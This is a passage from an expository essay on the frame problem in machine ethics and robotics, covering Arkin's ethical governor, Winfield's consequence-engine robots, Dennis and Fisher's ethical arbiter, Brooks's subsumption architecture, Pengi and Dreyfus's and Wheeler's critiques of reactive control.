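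Klincewicz illustrates this with another of Arkin's simulated missions. A drone has found a convoy of enemy vehicles in a kill zone. There is a hospital a short distance to the west, an apartment building to the north and a taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out every attack, and the drone is obliged to engage enemy convoys, so the governor searches for a place to drop the bomb. It rejects positions that would damage the hospital or the apartment building and selects one that spares both but may kill whoever is in the taxi.

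Klincewicz draws attention to the wording of Arkin's description, in which the governor seems to have weighed everything that matters. The drone has "encountered and discriminated" the convoy, and the taxi is "clearly identifiable", but this wording leaves out how the machine comes to represent a hospital as a hospital. The governor then goes on to "assess" and "determine" whether it may attack, which leaves out how it finds, among everything it could represent, the few facts that bear on the attack. In the simulation, the designers had done both jobs by putting three buildings and vehicles on the map and telling the drone what they were.

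One possible reply is that the governor's simple rules are good enough and that the robot only needs better computer vision. Klincewicz answers that judging whether an attack is militarily necessary, or whether someone is a legitimate target, is itself a search through a very large and poorly defined set of possibilities. Arkin does not pretend otherwise. The whole design assumes that robots will one day be able to identify targets accurately, which Arkin and colleagues say was beyond the technology of the time in most situations. (Klincewicz's further argument is that any software able to solve the relevance problem would be so complex, and so full of bugs, that enemies could hijack the weapons.)

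Klincewicz is right that the governor presupposes relevance, but the governor as designed would not freeze, because it checks a finite list of conditions and then stops. It would instead fail by acting rashly, since a fact that appears in none of the p's or o's in the logical test above cannot change the result. Suppose that the vehicles in the convoy have stopped to carry wounded villagers into the hospital. If no prohibition mentions this, the governor treats the convoy like any other. A designer could add a prohibition for this case, and then another for the next one. Freezing becomes a danger only if the designer abandons lists and has the robot work out for itself what is relevant.

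Soldiers know when to stop thinking, but they also kill civilians out of fear, anger or exhaustion, and Arkin claimed only that robots could do better than that. Klincewicz has identified a kind of mistake that the governor would make and a soldier might not, but the argument does not show how often it would happen.

### Can the designer restrict the domain?

If a battlefield has too many possibilities, perhaps the designer can put the robot somewhere with fewer. Anne Gerdes and Peter Øhrstrøm (2015) defend a version of this reply in *Issues in robot ethics*. They start from Arthur Prior, the founder of modern tense logic, who wrote in 1949 that we could infer our present obligation automatically if we had complete knowledge of the actual situation and the relevant moral rules. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm observe that this would take a God's-eye view. Because of the frame problem, they say, an engineer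 has to settle for a formal description of a restricted domain within a limited region of space and time.

Prior's logic represents the future as a branching tree. For example, an agent can bring about one of two situations tomorrow, and each can then develop in two ways, which gives four possible courses of events. The tree grows quickly because other people's choices also create branches. If ten more two-way choices follow the agent's own, there are 2¹¹, or 2,048, courses of events to evaluate. Prior thought it senseless to define our obligation as the act with the best total consequences, because those consequences depend on what other free agents go on to choose. Restricting the domain prunes the tree, because the robot then considers only certain people, objects and rules, and only for a limited time.

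This works best when the robot's task is narrow. Arkin's group later adapted the governor to monitor conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can make a patient's face hard to read, so a caregiver may miss how the patient feels, and the relationship suffers. The governor detects a few cues, such as raised voices, and responds with a remark or a gesture. Its designers can make a reasonable list of what matters in such a conversation, and a mistaken remark does little harm.

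But unexpected things can still happen within the boundaries of a robot's task. In Arkin's simulations, a funeral took place inside the kill zone, a restricted domain marked on a map before the mission. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm accept that someone will always be able to find a case in which a given system goes wrong, and that designers will have to keep revising it. They add that people also have to revise their moral views when they meet new cases, so this is not a failing particular to machines.

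They also think a formal system can miss something even in exactly the kind of case it was built for. Their example is from the film *I, Robot*, in which a robot can save only one of two people from drowning. It saves a detective rather than a 12-year-old girl because the detective has a better chance of survival. The detective believes a human would have tried to save the girl. Many people would defend the robot's choice, but the detective objects that it considered only the odds of survival.

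A designer who restricts the domain must therefore still draw its boundary, list what matters inside it, and give the robot a way to tell when the situation no longer fits the list. The third task is the hardest because a robot can't recognize an exception by checking the facts it already tracks; the drone that spares cemeteries, for example, can do so only because its list includes them.

### When the rules are complete but time runs out

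Even a robot that has all the relevant facts and rules may take too long to work out what they imply. *The Chidi Anagonye Problem in Machine Ethics* (Daniel Kasenberg, 2019) names this difficulty after a character in the television comedy *The Good Place*. Chidi is an ethicist who thinks so exhaustively about every decision that he never decides in time to do any good.

Kasenberg had run into the problem himself. He had written an algorithm that takes a set of moral norms, expressed in a logical language, and looks for the course of action that violates them as little as possible when they conflict. The time it needs grows exponentially with the number of norms. In a toy environment, it is quick with three or four norms but can take hours with seven or eight. If four norms took one second and eight took one hour, each extra norm would multiply the time by nearly eight, and ten norms would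 take two and a half days. Edith's care robot, with its duties about medicine, post, filming, promises and privacy, would soon have ten.

The governor avoids this problem because it only has to check one proposed action against a list, so doubling the list roughly doubles the work. Kasenberg's algorithm has to find the best of all the available courses of action, and the number of these grows very rapidly. The same thing happens even when no norms conflict. Suppose a care robot has time for only some of the jobs on its list, and the value of each job depends on which others get done. With 20 jobs there are 2²⁰ possible selections, or about a million. With 40 there are about a trillion, and a computer that evaluated a million selections per second would need nearly 13 days to evaluate them all.

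Computer scientists call a problem intractable if, in the worst case, every exact method of solving it needs time that grows this explosively. The philosopher Jakob Stenseke's thesis *How to build nice robots* (2025) examines how computing resources constrain ethical decisions. It includes a 2024 paper on decision problems from the three main families of ethical theory, which judge actions by their consequences, by duties or by the character they express. Most of these problems have some kind of tractability trouble, so a designer can't avoid it just by switching theories.

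This kind of result is about exact solutions to the hardest cases. It rules out a robot that always finds the morally best action, for any situation and any set of rules, in time to perform it. A robot might still find good solutions to ordinary cases quickly, as delivery companies do when they plan routes. The result applies to brains as much as to computers, and people manage to act decently without computing the best possible action.

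One remedy is to give the robot a deadline and have it do the best thing it has found by then. Kasenberg favours a similar approach based on bounded rationality, in which the robot considers only the most promising options, solves a simplified version of the problem, and stops at the first answer that is good enough. A deadline would have kept Dennett's second robot from still deliberating when the bomb went off, but whether the robot thinks of the bomb in time depends on what it considers first.

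The designer therefore has to decide in what order the robot considers things and what it does if it reaches the deadline without an answer. A weapon can hold its fire, but a car heading for a pedestrian has no neutral option. The right deadline also varies. The car has perhaps a second, while a patient asking for a painkiller can usually wait a few minutes. A robot could try to work out how long it has, but as Kasenberg points out, deciding how to spend its time also takes time.

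The robot also can't assume that it knows all its options. Kasenberg's example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers stipulate that these are the only two options. A real bystander might be able to shout a warning. Someone who sees the trolley when it is still miles away can walk over and tell the workers to move, so weighing one death against five would waste time.

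### Simulating the consequences

Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built a robot that works to a strict deadline. Instead of deducing consequences from axioms, it runs a simulation of itself and its surroundings many times faster than real time. They call the simulator and the program that runs it a consequence engine. As Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe it, the robot repeats four steps:

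1. It generates a set of candidate actions, such as moving to various nearby points.
2. It simulates each action, together with what the people nearby will probably do in the meantime.
3. It scores each outcome for danger, separately for the robot and for each person, from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal).
4. It filters the actions. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, it keeps the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise it keeps those that are least dangerous to the person, even if they put the robot at risk.

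Suppose that a person is walking towards a hole in the ground and the robot has four options:

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls in |

The danger to the person differs between actions, so the robot picks the action with the lowest danger score, which is bumping into the person. The robot also scores standing still, which addresses the earlier difficulty that a robot can do wrong by doing nothing. It can work out that it ought to intervene, but only if it simulates the harm it would prevent.

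Winfield and colleagues experimented with small wheeled robots, using one as the rescuer and one or two as stand-ins for humans. The "hole" they had to avoid existed only in software. The stand-ins could not detect it, but they swerved to avoid collisions, so the rescuer could save one by getting in its way. The engine began a new cycle of simulations every half second. The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so each cycle allowed about 300 seconds of simulated time (0.5 × 600). The robot simulated each action 10 seconds ahead, so it could test about 30 actions per cycle.

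In the first trial the rescuer was alone, and it avoided the hole every time. In the second, one stand-in headed for the hole, and in every run the rescuer left its route, deflected the stand-in and then carried on to its own goal.

In the third trial, two stand-ins headed for the hole from equal distances. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved both of them in 3, one in 16, and neither in 14. In one of the failures, the rescuer had detected both dangers by about six seconds in, but two seconds later it was still trying to go to both stand-ins at once. When it was too late to reach either, it turned round and went on to its goal.

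The rescuer had trouble because the two rescues scored about equally and it had no way to commit to one of them. This differs from Hamlet's problem, since the rescuer had exactly the facts it needed, without getting lost in irrelevant detail, and finished its calculations on time, every half second. Most of its successes came from chance differences in where and when the robots started, which made one danger show up before the other. A tie-breaking rule would probably have prevented many of the failures, but Winfield and colleagues deliberately left one out on the grounds that choosing whom to save is an ethical decision, not an engineering one.

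The frame problem is easier to see in how the designers met the deadline. Simulating moves to every part of the arena would have taken too long, so they limited the simulation to a grid of 30 points in a square metre around the hole and the goal. They also added a term to the scores that drew the rescuer towards any robot in danger. The designers had therefore decided in advance where the rescuer would look and roughly what it would do there. They had also fixed the simulated world beforehand, so the rescuer could not have responded to a second hole.

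### Humanoid robots and Asimov's laws

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, tried the same approach on small humanoid NAO robots. Under the rules, taken from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, a robot must protect humans from harm, obey orders unless this conflicts with protecting humans, and protect itself unless this conflicts with either of the first two rules. A blue robot had an added "ethical layer" that simulated and scored its options about once a second, while a red robot played the human. The room had two tables, A and B, and the experimenters labelled one of them dangerous in the software.

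They ran four experiments with the same code, changing only the robots' goals, the orders and the location of the danger:

- Table B was dangerous, and the blue robot was initially heading there. The human stood still and said nothing. The blue robot changed course and went to table A.
- The situation was the same, but the human ordered the blue robot to go to B. It went, despite the danger to itself.
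- Table A was dangerous, and the human was walking towards it. The blue robot, which had been heading for B, stepped into the human's path. To do this it had to go closer to the danger than the human did.
- The human again walked towards the dangerous table A, but first ordered the blue robot to go to B. The blue robot disobeyed until it had stopped the human, and then went to B as ordered.

The robot behaved as Asimov's laws require in all four experiments, but the situations were very simple. The layer never compared more than five options: the two tables and three points along the human's predicted path. Vanderelst and Winfield defend such a short list by citing evidence that people, too, seem to consider only two or three strategies at a time. Even if they do, that doesn't explain how people come up with the right two or three. In these experiments, the program always included points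 in the human's path, so someone had already thought of stepping in front of the human as a way to help.

The designers also supplied everything the robot knew about people. Its model of a human consisted of four assumptions: humans walk in a straight line to their goal, are less safe the closer they get to the dangerous place, stop when a robot is within half a metre, and like robots to follow their orders. The robot inferred the human's goal from the direction of the human's gaze. It scored safety with a smooth curve based on distance d in metres:

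Safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

The score is close to 0 at the dangerous table and close to 1 half a metre away. The layer treats the human as safe above 0.75, or about 36 centimetres from the table. Vanderelst and Winfield say that they chose the numbers in the curve arbitrarily and that others give similar results. The robot measures harm only by distance from the table, so if the human had stopped walking because of chest pains, it would have recorded a successful rescue.

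In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Winfield classifies the Bristol robot as an explicit ethical agent but also calls it an "ethical zombie", because it has to follow the harm-minimizing rules in its code and cannot justify its decisions. He quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thinks it is fair to say that the robot takes account of one kind of moral consideration, consequences, but that this is much less than being able to choose the right action all things considered.

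Still, simulation makes physical side effects much easier to foresee than deduction does. If Dennett's first robot had simulated pulling out the wagon, the simulated bomb would have come out with it, and nobody would have needed to write an axiom about things that sit on wagons. A simulator also leaves the walls the same colour without proving anything about them. The Bristol robot also avoids most of the work of updating, because it starts each cycle from fresh measurements. Its prediction that the stand-in will move in a straight line is slightly wrong, but the error shrinks as the two robots get closer and the simulation restarts.

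Simulating an action's physical effects does not reveal side effects that are not physical. If Edith's robot simulated opening her post, the simulation would show an envelope tearing and a letter unfolding, but not that she had withdrawn her permission that morning, because nothing in the simulated kitchen depends on her permission.

### A separate evidence-gatherer for each moral feature

Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, computer scientists at the University of Liverpool, propose a way for robots to consider more than physical safety. They point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) that simulation is a poor way to detect threats to someone's free will or to privacy within a family. A robot that has to consider several morally relevant features needs several methods of gathering evidence. In their design, a separate module handles each feature. The robot's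 controller sends its options to a central program, the ethical arbiter. Each module reports how the options would affect its feature, and the arbiter weighs the reports and replies to the controller.

The design has practical advantages. A safety module can run a fast simulation while the arbiter works from explicit rules that people can read. Engineers can also check the arbiter's reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence. The design partly eases the relevance problem too, because each module handles only one question, so a safety module doesn't have to process information about promises.

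Dennis and Fisher say that the architecture solves none of the problems they discuss, and they leave open what should count as a feature. Existing systems differ widely on this. GenEth, a program that learns from the judgements of ethicists, has used a list that includes both "maximise good" and keeping the robot ready for work, which mostly means keeping its battery charged. Another system, designed for unmanned aircraft, treats colliding with people and colliding with aircraft as separate features, though both are matters of safety. If a feature is missing from the list, the robot has no module to report on it.

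Even a feature on the list can be hard to monitor. Suppose Edith's robot has a privacy module and is about to open her bedroom curtains. To detect the privacy risk, the module has to connect the curtains with the fact that she is getting dressed and that a neighbour is repairing the roof opposite. On another morning, the relevant fact might be a letter left open on the table when a visitor arrives. Dividing the relevance problem by topic makes each part smaller, but each part is still open-ended because almost anything in the house could bear on it.

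Some evidence also becomes available only when the robot looks for it. Dennis and Fisher's example is a robot that helps someone who smokes at home. People are entitled to smoke in their own homes, but it matters whether they understand the risks. The robot might therefore need to find out whether the smoker knows them, and then not interfere. A module that only evaluates options from the controller can't do this unless asking is one of those options. The same difficulty affected the NAO robots. Dennis and Fisher observe that the controller must already have been using ethical considerations implicitly when it chose which options to send to the ethical layer. They report that the Bristol group was working on a layer that could request more options when none was ethical enough. Such a layer could still judge its options only by the features it already had.

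## How does a reactive robot work without a model of the world?

Arkin's governor and the Bristol robots all consult a description of the situation before they act. Mobile robots had worked roughly this way since the late 1960s, when the research institute SRI built one called Shakey. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, calls the arrangement sense-model-plan-act. The robot takes readings, builds a two- or three-dimensional model from them, searches the model for a route to its goal, and then follows the route. It needs no new readings while it plans, because everything the planner uses is in the model.

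The robots Shakey and the Stanford Cart both relied on an explicit world model, a stored description that an agent updates and consults to predict what its actions would do. Shakey and its early successors were very slow, although their programs ran on large computers outside the robot and their builders had simplified the rooms for them. Most of the computing went into perception and building the model, and little into planning. The model also went out of date whenever something changed without the robot detecting it, so the robots needed their surroundings to stay still. Shakey's experimenters had a "gremlin" who secretly moved a block, but usually only once in a run of many hours, and Shakey would detect the change only if it affected its current task. The Stanford Cart miscalculated its position because shadows moved with the sun.

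In 1984, Brooks began building robots at MIT with a reactive architecture, in which current sensing drives action directly, with little or no stored state and no planning. He divided his robots into modules by activity. One module avoids obstacles, another wanders and another follows walls. Each connects sensors to motors, and all of them run at once. In *Intelligence Without Representation* (1991), Brooks calls such modules "activity producers". A sense-model-plan-act robot instead has separate modules for perception, modelling and planning, and none of them alone can make the robot act.

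### Small machines joined by wires

Brooks introduced his version of this design, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). It is built from finite-state machines, each of which is always in one of a small, fixed number of states and changes state when a particular event occurs. Each machine has a few registers, which hold numbers, and a few timers. Wires between the machines carry short messages, typically of 8 or 16 bits and on some robots only one. A message can hold a distance or a heading, but not a sentence about the world. A new message overwrites the contents of the receiving machine's register, even if the machine has not read them yet. A sender may well issue ten messages for every one that the receiver reads.

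The machines form layers, and a higher layer takes control of a lower one through extra wires that tap into the existing ones. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, describes two kinds of tap:

- Inhibition acts on a machine's output. A message on the tap blocks all traffic on the output wire for a moment.
- Suppression acts on a machine's input. A message on the tap blocks the usual traffic and takes its place, and the receiving machine can't tell the difference.

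In most of Brooks's robots, the clocks ticked every 0.04 seconds, and a message on a tap blocked the lower layer's signals for two ticks. To keep control, a higher layer therefore had to send a message at least every 0.08 seconds. If it stopped, the lower layer's signals got through again almost immediately.

The engineer builds and debugs the bottom layer first, then adds the next one without changing what already works. A higher layer may rely on a lower one, but the lower one keeps working if the higher one fails. In the original version, no machine can read another's registers, and no version has a central store of what the robot has found out. A three-layer system can fit on a single chip with 256 logic gates, as it did in Brooks's toy-car robots, Tom and Jerry.

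### Allen crosses a room

Brooks's first robot of this kind, Allen, sensed its surroundings by sonar and had three layers:

- **Avoid.** Each sonar echo counts as a force pushing the robot away, and the force weakens with the square of the distance. The layer adds up the forces and, if the total is large enough, moves the robot in the resulting direction. A separate reflex stops the robot if something is right in front of it while it is moving forward.
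- **Wander.** Every ten seconds or so, this layer picks a random heading, adds the repulsive forces to it, and suppresses the avoid layer's direction with the result.
- **Explore.** This layer looks for distant places and generates a heading towards one, which suppresses the wandering direction. The repulsive forces still get added in.

If a visitor walks up to Allen in the middle of a room, the echoes strengthen and Allen scurries away. When the visitor leaves, Allen wanders until the explore layer finds a long clear stretch towards a doorway and takes over. As Allen heads there, a second visitor may step in from the left.

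Suppose the pull towards the doorway has a strength of 1, and an obstacle one metre away also pushes with a strength of 1 (both numbers are invented). If the visitor is two metres away, at 45 degrees to the left of Allen's course, the push is 1/2² = 0.25, and the sum of the two forces turns Allen about 12 degrees to the right. If the visitor is one metre away at the same angle, Allen turns about 68 degrees. If the visitor jumps into its path, the reflex stops Allen. Once the visitor has gone, the next sonar reading contains no echo, so the push disappears and Allen heads for the doorway again, with no record of the visitor to delete.

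Allen does keep some information. Because the avoid layer pushes it off course, the explore layer has to measure how far it has travelled, which it does by tracking the movement of the wheels (odometry). If someone picked Allen up and put it down facing the other way, the wheels would not register the change and the layer's estimate would be wrong. Brooks describes this top layer as non-reactive, and says that a subsumption system "can certainly have state". But almost everything Allen does to avoid hitting people depends only on the latest echoes.

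### Herbert and the soda cans

Herbert relied even less on memory. Jonathan Connell programmed it to wander around offices, take empty soda cans from people's desks and bring them back to where it had started. It had more than 40 behaviours running on 24 processors, according to Connell's report *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature* (1989). Connell and Brooks's group decided that the robot should keep no information for longer than three seconds and that its behaviours should not send each other messages. Each behaviour read the sensors independently, and a fixed order of priority determined which behaviour's command reached the motors.

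Herbert's behaviours coordinated through their effects on the world. When the laser scanner picked out something shaped like a can, one behaviour drove the robot until its arm was lined up with it. The arm's behaviours monitored the wheels and began to search when the wheels stopped turning, without receiving a signal from the first behaviour that there was a can to pick up. The arm moved the hand until its two fingers were on either side of the can. The can then broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close, and the arm pulled back.

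To get home, Herbert used rules such as "when passing through a door southbound, turn left". It had one set of rules for the way out and another for the way back, and the distance between its fingers determined which set applied, so it didn't need to remember having found a can. If the can slipped out on the way home, the fingers would presumably close further and the outbound rules would apply again. A robot that had stored the fact "I am holding a can" would keep heading home until something corrected it. Herbert could also benefit from luck, because if a person put a can between its fingers, the hand closed and the arm pulled back as usual.

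Herbert did not plan routes or build maps, though people who saw it thought it did both. The evidence for its separate skills is good. Brooks reports tens of trials of finding cans, more than 100 successful pick-ups and many hours of navigation. The evidence for the whole task is much weaker, since he mentions only one run in which Herbert did everything in sequence. This was partly because its chips worked loose about every 15 minutes.

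Brooks jokes that Herbert's job was to "steal" the cans. The word is fair, because Herbert couldn't use its infrared beam to tell whether a can was abandoned or someone was saving it.

### What Brooks rejected

Brooks concluded from robots like these, in *Intelligence Without Representation*, that it is better "to use the world as its own model". He wrote elsewhere that the world is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot needs to sense it appropriately and often enough. *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020) quotes his stronger hypothesis that representation is "the wrong unit of abstraction in building the bulkiest parts of intelligent ...". This hypothesis covers intelligence in general, including human intelligence, and a can-collecting robot is weak evidence for it. Brooks accepted that only experiment would settle the matter.

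Brooks allowed a robot to have partial models of the world, in which a layer extracts only the aspects it needs. He rejected the traditional schemes, in which a symbol stands for each object and the robot tracks every object over time, and he also rejected explicit representations of goals. Many readers thought he meant that a robot should contain no representation of the world at all, but he replied that this was a misreading.

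His example is Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić programmed to map office corridors. Toto represents each landmark as a small group of finite-state machines, with links to the groups for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activates the group for the destination. The activation spreads along the links until it reaches the group for Toto's current position, where it indicates which way to go next. Toto can therefore predict the next landmark and find a short route without a central program that reads the map.

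So "no world model" is a matter of degree in Brooks's work. If workmen block a corridor overnight, Toto's map will still include it in the morning. Nobody had to write an axiom that corridors persist, because a register keeps its contents until a new message overwrites them. This is the "sleeping dog" strategy built into the hardware, and it can go wrong in the same way. A subsumption robot avoids the frame problem only to the extent that it reads what it needs from its sensors.

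### The bee that is chasing me

Philip Agre and David Chapman, two graduate students at MIT, reached a similar position with a program that plays the video game Pengo. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) presents it as a program whose behaviour looks planned although it has no explicit model of the world. In the game, the player controls a penguin in a maze of ice cubes. Bees kill the penguin by stinging it or kicking an ice cube into it, and the penguin can kill bees only by kicking ice cubes at them.

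A conventional program would give every bee and ice cube a name, such as BEE-34, and keep a list of facts about each. Pengi instead refers to things by their role in what it is doing, such as the-bee-I-am-attacking or the-ice-cube-I-am-kicking. Agre (1988), in *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life*, calls this deictic representation, after the linguists' term for words like "this" and "here" whose reference depends on the speaker's situation. The long names are only for the designers' convenience. A bee is the-bee-I-am-attacking because Pengi is keeping track of it and manoeuvring against it. If Pengi turns to another bee, it can do everything it could do with the first, without transferring facts or filling in variables.

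Pengi can carry out a two-kick attack without planning it. When no ice cube is in line with the bee, the penguin can kick one cube so that it slides into a second cube and stops in line with the bee. The penguin then walks round behind the first cube and kicks it again. A conventional planner would work out both kicks beforehand and make the second because it had completed the first. Pengi makes the second kick because the cube is now in line with the bee and the path between them is clear, regardless of how the cube got there. If a bee knocks the cube away before the second kick, Pengi responds to the new situation.

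The circuit that makes these decisions consists only of logic gates and has no memory, but the visual system stores a few markers that it can attach to items on the screen. After kicking a cube, for example, Pengi keeps one marker on it, looks along its path for the first thing in the way, and puts another marker there. This identifies what the cube is about to hit. Agre admits that the distinction between this and running a simulation is less sharp than it looks. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, denies that Pengi is reactive, because it can respond differently to the same picture depending on where its markers are. Pengi is therefore not a memoryless policy, a rule that chooses each action from the current observation alone.

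Pengi played slightly better than Agre, who says it won from time to time. But it could always see the whole board. Agre and Chapman had also chosen which roles it could recognize, which Agre says was difficult only because they first had to understand the game in detail. Chapman adds that Pengi works in only one domain, does not improve with practice, and is "blind" in some kinds of new situation.

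An agent that refers to things by role can also miss a side effect of its actions. Agre describes using a coffee mug to hold down a newspaper outside a café. When he picked up the mug to take a sip, the paper began to blow away. The mug had two roles, the-cup-I-am-drinking-from and the paperweight, and he had not connected them. Dennett's first robot made the same sort of mistake when it pulled out the wagon with the bomb on it. Agre thinks such mistakes are the default when one object has two roles, although a person may learn from them to notice that the cup and the paperweight are the same thing.

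### Where the frame axioms went

A reasoning robot uses frame axioms to update its description of the world after it acts and to predict where a plan would lead. A reactive robot reads its sensors again instead of updating a description, and it does not predict the results of plans.

The difference is visible in the form of the rules. Reiter's successor-state axioms define F(do(a,s)), the truth of a fact after an action. A memoryless policy can be written as

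action = π(observation)

where π stands for whatever the circuits compute. The formula does not mention do(a,s) or any earlier situation, so there is nothing for a frame axiom to be about.

A reasoning robot needed a frame axiom to conclude that the object it had painted blue was still blue in the garden. If a robot needs to know the colour only when the object is in front of it, it can check with a camera instead. The camera will register red if the object fell into a pot of red paint on the way, so nobody has to list that exception.

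Chapman shows the same thing in the toy world of blocks, where AI researchers had long studied the frame problem. In one day he wrote Blockhead, a program that copies a stack of labelled blocks using a decision-making circuit of 152 gates. One problem has 45 blocks, which can be arranged in 45! (about 10⁵⁶) ways, and Blockhead represents none of these arrangements. When it needs a block, it puts one marker on that block and another on the top of the pile it is in. If the markers coincide, the block is free; otherwise, Blockhead moves the top block to the table and looks again. It keeps no record of what it has moved. It also doesn't need an axiom for Gryz's case, in which lifting one block makes another land on a third, because it would find the fallen block when it next looked at the pile, and move it.

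Blockhead's task was easier than a real robot's because its simulated eye took the positions of the blocks directly from the program that ran the toy world. Blockhead shows that a system with good perception can make these decisions without a stored model, but it does not show that good perception is easy to build.

Each new action in a model-based robot needs its own frame axioms, but a new behaviour in a reactive robot needs none, so the designer of a reactive robot avoids more work as the number of actions grows. The designer must still decide which behaviour takes priority if a new one competes with the old ones for the motors.

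A reactive robot does not predict the effects of its actions, so it may notice a danger too late. If Dennett's first robot had been reactive, it could have discovered that the bomb was coming along only by seeing it on the moving wagon. A reactive robot must also be able to sense the relevant fact at the moment it acts. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh objected in 1991 that much of what people do depends on more than what they can currently perceive.

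### The soda-can room again

Briggs's M1, the robot that must not knock over the red tower, can be rebuilt in Brooks's style. The bottom layer turns the operator's movement commands into signals to the wheels. A second layer reads a forward-facing camera and a forward-facing range sensor. Whenever the middle of the image is red and the range is under 30 centimetres, this layer blocks the wire that carries the "forward" signal to the wheels.

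This prevents M1's failure. When the operator lines the robot up with the red tower and tells it to go straight, the robot drives up to the tower and stops, without the inference that M1 lacked.

The halting layer also removes most of the work that threatened to paralyse M1, which would have had to predict the result of every possible sequence of commands. The new robot checks one reading instead of predicting results. With a clock like those in Brooks's robots, it would do this 25 times a second, so at half a metre per second it would move only two centimetres between checks. Any sequence that would drive it forwards into a visible red tower leaves it stationary in front of the cans. A malicious operator could still turn it round and back it into the tower, but a second camera at the rear would prevent that.

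The other cases that Briggs raises are harder:

- If the red tower stands directly behind a green one, the camera registers green. The robot drives on and the falling green cans hit the red ones.
- If the robot knocks over a neighbouring tower and this topples into the red one, the red tower may never have been in front of the camera.
- If the robot can throw things, stopping the wheels does not stop a can that is already in the air.
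- If someone paints the red tower green, the robot will knock it down. If someone paints one of the operator's towers red, the robot will refuse to touch it.

The layer also can't respond to speech, because no wire connects it to the speech recognizer. The operator's lie that the red tower is really green therefore has no effect on it. For the same reason, the robot would go on protecting the red tower even if its owner really had given it away.

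A designer could deal with some of these cases by adding layers, such as one that stops the robot before any tower with something red near it. It would still be the designer who thought of toppling towers and who chose red, and Dreyfus made a similar complaint about Brooks's robots. But none of the remaining failures comes from a missing frame axiom. M1 stores facts about towers and owners, so if it can move, throw and repaint things, someone has to state that moving a tower doesn't change its colour and that painting it doesn't change its owner. The halting layer stores neither colours nor owners, so it has no facts to carry over from one moment to the next, however many actions the designer adds, and the logical frame problem does not arise.

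## Does reactive control solve the problem or hand it to the designer?

The rebuilt soda-can robot stops at the red tower because its designer chose the colour red. Brooks thought that such robots had dealt with the frame problem by using the world as their own model. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, calls Brooks's approach an important advance but argues that his robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem" because they respond only to fixed features of their surroundings. Such a robot never has to find out what is relevant, since its sensors pick up only the few things its designer has already decided might be relevant. Dreyfus makes the same complaint about Pengi. When an ice cube is close to the penguin, a rule determines the response, and nothing that happens in one game changes what Pengi treats as relevant in the next.

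Dreyfus contrasts this with how people behave in a classroom. They ignore the chalk dust in the corners and attend to the chalk marks on the board. If the room gets too warm, the windows, which nobody had been thinking about, become relevant. An engineer could give a robot a layer that opens the window whenever the temperature passes 25 °C. But the robot would also open it during an exam with roadworks outside, or when a child was leaning against the glass, because the layer detects the temperature but not how its significance changes with the situation.

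Dreyfus does not fully explain how people recognize what is relevant either. In one of his examples, someone betting on a horse race normally considers the horse's age, past performance and jockey, but can also see that it matters if the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. Dreyfus explains this by saying that experience reshapes the brain until relevant things simply draw our attention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this leaves out how people work out what is relevant when anything might be.

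The charge against Brooks is still accurate, and it applies to more than reactive robots. Arkin's governor and the Bristol robots had world models, but their designers also supplied the list of what mattered. A robot without a world model doesn't need frame axioms, but it still needs that list.

### Relevance within a context and between contexts

Wheeler defends reactive robots against part of this charge. He and Dreyfus agree that reasoning machines fall into the regress of contexts because they start from neutral data, such as light intensities, and have to add significance afterwards. Wheeler argues that a special-purpose mechanism avoids the regress because it works in only one context.

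His main example is Barbara Webb's robotic model of how a female cricket finds a mate. When a male sings, the female's eardrum nearer to him vibrates more strongly, so she can reach him by moving towards that side. She also has to ignore every other noise. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, connect her eardrums to her movements, and their activity fades at a rate that matches the rhythm of the right song, so a sound with the wrong rhythm does not produce the right movements. The cricket therefore doesn't have to identify a sound and then judge whether it is relevant.

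Wheeler divides the frame problem in two on this basis. The intra-context problem is how a machine can act flexibly and appropriately within a context. The inter-context problem is how it can do so when new contexts keep arising and nobody can say how many there will be. He thinks mechanisms like the cricket's dispose of the first problem, even if they contain representations. Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues built a robot that steers towards a light using motion detectors modelled partly on a fly's eye. As it moves, it makes a temporary map of the directions of obstacles, without calculating their shapes or absolute positions. It then picks the clear heading closest to the light, moves again and makes a new map. The map is a kind of model, but it holds only what the robot needs for steering, so the robot has nothing irrelevant to sort through.

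If Wheeler is right, relevance stays manageable because the job is narrow, not because there is no model. But this does not fully answer Dreyfus, who could ask who made the job narrow. Natural selection tuned the cricket's nerve cells to the song, and an engineer has to do the equivalent for a robot.

Wheeler concedes that special-purpose mechanisms alone don't explain how an agent copes with new contexts. To explain this, he turns to GasNets, small artificial neural networks in which simulated gases spread between the units and change how whole regions of the network respond. Researchers have produced GasNets for simple homing and discrimination tasks using evolutionary algorithms, which breed new controllers from the best performers of the previous generation. The researchers had to decide what counted as the best performance. Wheeler suggests that GasNets' ability to reorganize themselves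 might also let them switch between contexts, though he calls the evidence "far from decisive".

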